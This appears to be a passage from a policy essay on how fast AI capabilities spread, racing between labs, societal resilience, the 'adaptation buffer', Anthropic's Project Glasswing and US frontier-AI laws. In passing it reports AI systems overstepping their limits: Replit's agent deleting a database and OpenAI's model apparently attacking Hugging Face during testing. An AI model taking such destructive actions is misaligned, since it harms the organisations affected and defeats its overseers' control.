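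Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where to set the limit, who should set it and how to enforce it. In hindsight, they think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm. They made that judgment in June 2026, the month before the attack on Hugging Face.

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) proposes that regulators decide whether to release an AI system immediately or first test it in a sandbox (a closed trial) and then release or withdraw it. This is sensible as long as the trial stays closed, but OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute both had their incidents during tests.

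### When somebody ignores the limit

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a sector that adopts too early adds its own damage if the disaster comes but can't make the disaster come sooner, so it does little harm to anyone else's plans. Koh and Sanguanmoo's model has only one firm, which can't break the limit. Neither model allows for a permissive deployer who starts the harm early.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, do consider what happens when one party breaks away, though their parties are firms developing AI. Each of two firms chooses its speed, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety, which includes alignment research and the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed pace, slower than a firm at full speed. Whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The risk depends only on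 the leader, so a firm's restraint does not protect it if the other one races.

If the risk is low, each firm does better by racing, whatever its rival does. If it is high, the firms can keep to a safe pace without a government making them. At levels of risk in between, either racing or the safe pace can last. In one such example from Fudenberg and Koh, two equally advanced firms each earn 0.40 in the model's units if they always keep to the safe pace and 0.345 if they race. But a firm with a small lead earns 0.340 if it slows down and its rival never does, slightly less than if it keeps racing. So both may race even though both would be better off if neither did.

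Secrecy makes this worse. A firm that can hide its progress gets a bigger lead before its rival reacts if it abandons the safe pace. At intermediate risk, the safe pace can then last only if firms can't hide their progress for long. AI companies use their newest models internally before anyone else sees them.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) applies similar reasoning to countries. In the paper, the follower starts six months behind and closes part of the gap every month by picking up the leader's ideas, so a leader that slows down alone soon loses its lead.

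In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each side keeps to the safe pace because it fears how its rival would respond. That fear might work between two large labs that watch each other, but it doesn't restrain a hobbyist with an OpenClaw agent, who isn't racing anyone and whom nobody is watching.

### Building resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor would use the available time mainly to build resilience. Some of their proposals have little to do with AI itself, such as protecting the free press and fair labour markets. Others would strengthen government by hiring technical experts, funding research on AI risks and requiring developers of high-stakes systems to be transparent. They also want early-warning systems, compulsory incident reports, protection for whistleblowers, and incentives for defenders to adopt AI.

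They think all of these would help however AI turns out, which they do not claim for open model releases.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) defines the aim of adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given level of diffusion of a given capability. By this definition, a country could fall behind even while adoption stood still, if attackers' tools improved and its defences did not.

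### Defences have to spread too

Many of these measures work only when organisations adopt them, which happens slowly. In their second Knight First Amendment Institute essay, a reply to Thompson, Kapoor and Narayanan want schools, hospitals, power grids, small businesses and government bodies to use AI to attack their own systems and find security flaws. They add that these organisations currently lack the capacity to defend themselves. Hospitals that kept the old version of Epic's sepsis tool for three years after a better one came out are unlikely to rebuild their network security in months.

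Defenders may have only months, because attackers skip the slow process of adoption and, by Kapoor and Narayanan's estimate, public models trail the best ones by a few months at most. Anything that slows organisations in general delays the defence but not the attack, so slow adoption may add to the danger from attackers.

Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge most of this problem. They write that decades of "accumulating veto points and creeping proceduralism" have weakened the US government's ability to act, and that resilience depends on things the government does badly, such as passing laws, funding defences and getting agencies to work together. When they wrote, they had yet to see concrete federal action even on measures that both sides of the AI debate support, such as transparency and auditing. In November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues called resilience the most neglected defence. They treat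 these failings as a reason for governments to improve, but the failings are an equally good reason to doubt that slow diffusion leaves society much time.

The objection is weaker for defences that a few suppliers can install for everyone, because these can spread as fast as a new model does. An email provider can improve its filters for all its customers at once, and a browser maker can block a malicious site for all its users. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders without their customers doing anything.

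### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner describes the time available to prepare for misuse more precisely. Her "adaptation buffer" begins when it is clear what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and ends when models that can do it are widely available. The buffer exists because the first model with a given ability is expensive to build, but reproducing that ability then becomes much cheaper. She writes that something that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip only a couple of years later. Kapoor and Narayanan's figure of a few months may be shorter because a public model can be dangerous long before it fits on a laptop.

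Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Companies can hold back a new ability for a while, and researchers can forecast it sooner, for example by running trials of how much models help people make bioweapons. She does not include slow adoption, and in her account slow organisations use up the buffer.

She also warns that the buffer may be too short, or the necessary changes too hard, to prevent catastrophic attacks. She limits the idea to misuse, because people have no experience of dealing with machines more capable than themselves. The attack on Hugging Face shows why that limit matters. OpenAI's main model did its damage before anyone outside the company could use it, so outsiders had no buffer.

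### Project Glasswing

Some defenders can move fast, and in 2026 Anthropic tried to give them a head start. In April it withheld its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public because of its hacking ability, and gave it to selected organisations to secure their software under Project Glasswing. Epoch AI, a research organisation, concluded in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. On 9 June Anthropic launched a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, June 2026). By then the selected organisations had had exclusive access to this class of Anthropic model for about two months.

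AI found software flaws much faster than anyone fixed them. The security firm VulnCheck critically reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI. It counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026). So about 4% of the total had a recorded fix.

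That figure probably overstates the problem, since some reports may be recent and maintainers may have fixed flaws without anyone updating the ledger. Attackers also exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws, by VulnCheck's estimate in Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026). If that share applied to the unfixed flaws in the ledger, attackers would exploit about 70 of them. But a single flaw in widely used software can expose thousands of organisations.

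Large companies can do much better. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, October 2026), but the fixes protect only the customers who install them.

The reply that defenders can move fast is therefore right about well-staffed software companies and about finding flaws, but much less convincing about the steps that follow. A maintainer, who may be an unpaid volunteer, has to check each report, write a fix and test it, and then every user has to install it. Narayanan and Kapoor's theory of diffusion predicts this kind of delay, in which a better tool leaves the human part of the job as slow as before. They called programmes like Glasswing "important but insufficient on their own", and the ledger supports that judgement.

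### The legal timetable

Lawmakers have acted on AI faster than the early history of car safety would suggest. The dates below come from *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026).

| Rule | Starts | Time since Replit's agent deleted a database (July 2025) | Compared with the Hugging Face attack (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
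| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Almost 6 months | 6 months before |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Almost 18 months | Almost 6 months after |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Almost 18 months | Almost 6 months after |
| Independent audits under SB 315 | 2028 | At least 29 months | At least 17 months after |

The audits seem to start reasonably soon compared with the speed of ordinary adoption. If the share of American employers using AI keeps growing at its recent rate, it will be about 40% at the start of 2028, so audits will begin before most firms have adopted any AI.

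The earliest audits would come 17 months after the attack, which looks late given how fast the labs are moving. At the pace METR estimated for Anthropic, those 17 months would bring as much progress as 32 months did before.

The laws also cover little of the harm seen so far. They apply to large developers (in New York, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue), so they don't cover hobbyists, criminals or small firms whose agents make mistakes. California's law, though already in force, did not require OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face.

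Congress had passed none of its three major proposals on frontier AI by early December 2026, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026). One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, similar to the speed limit Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend. Most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start.
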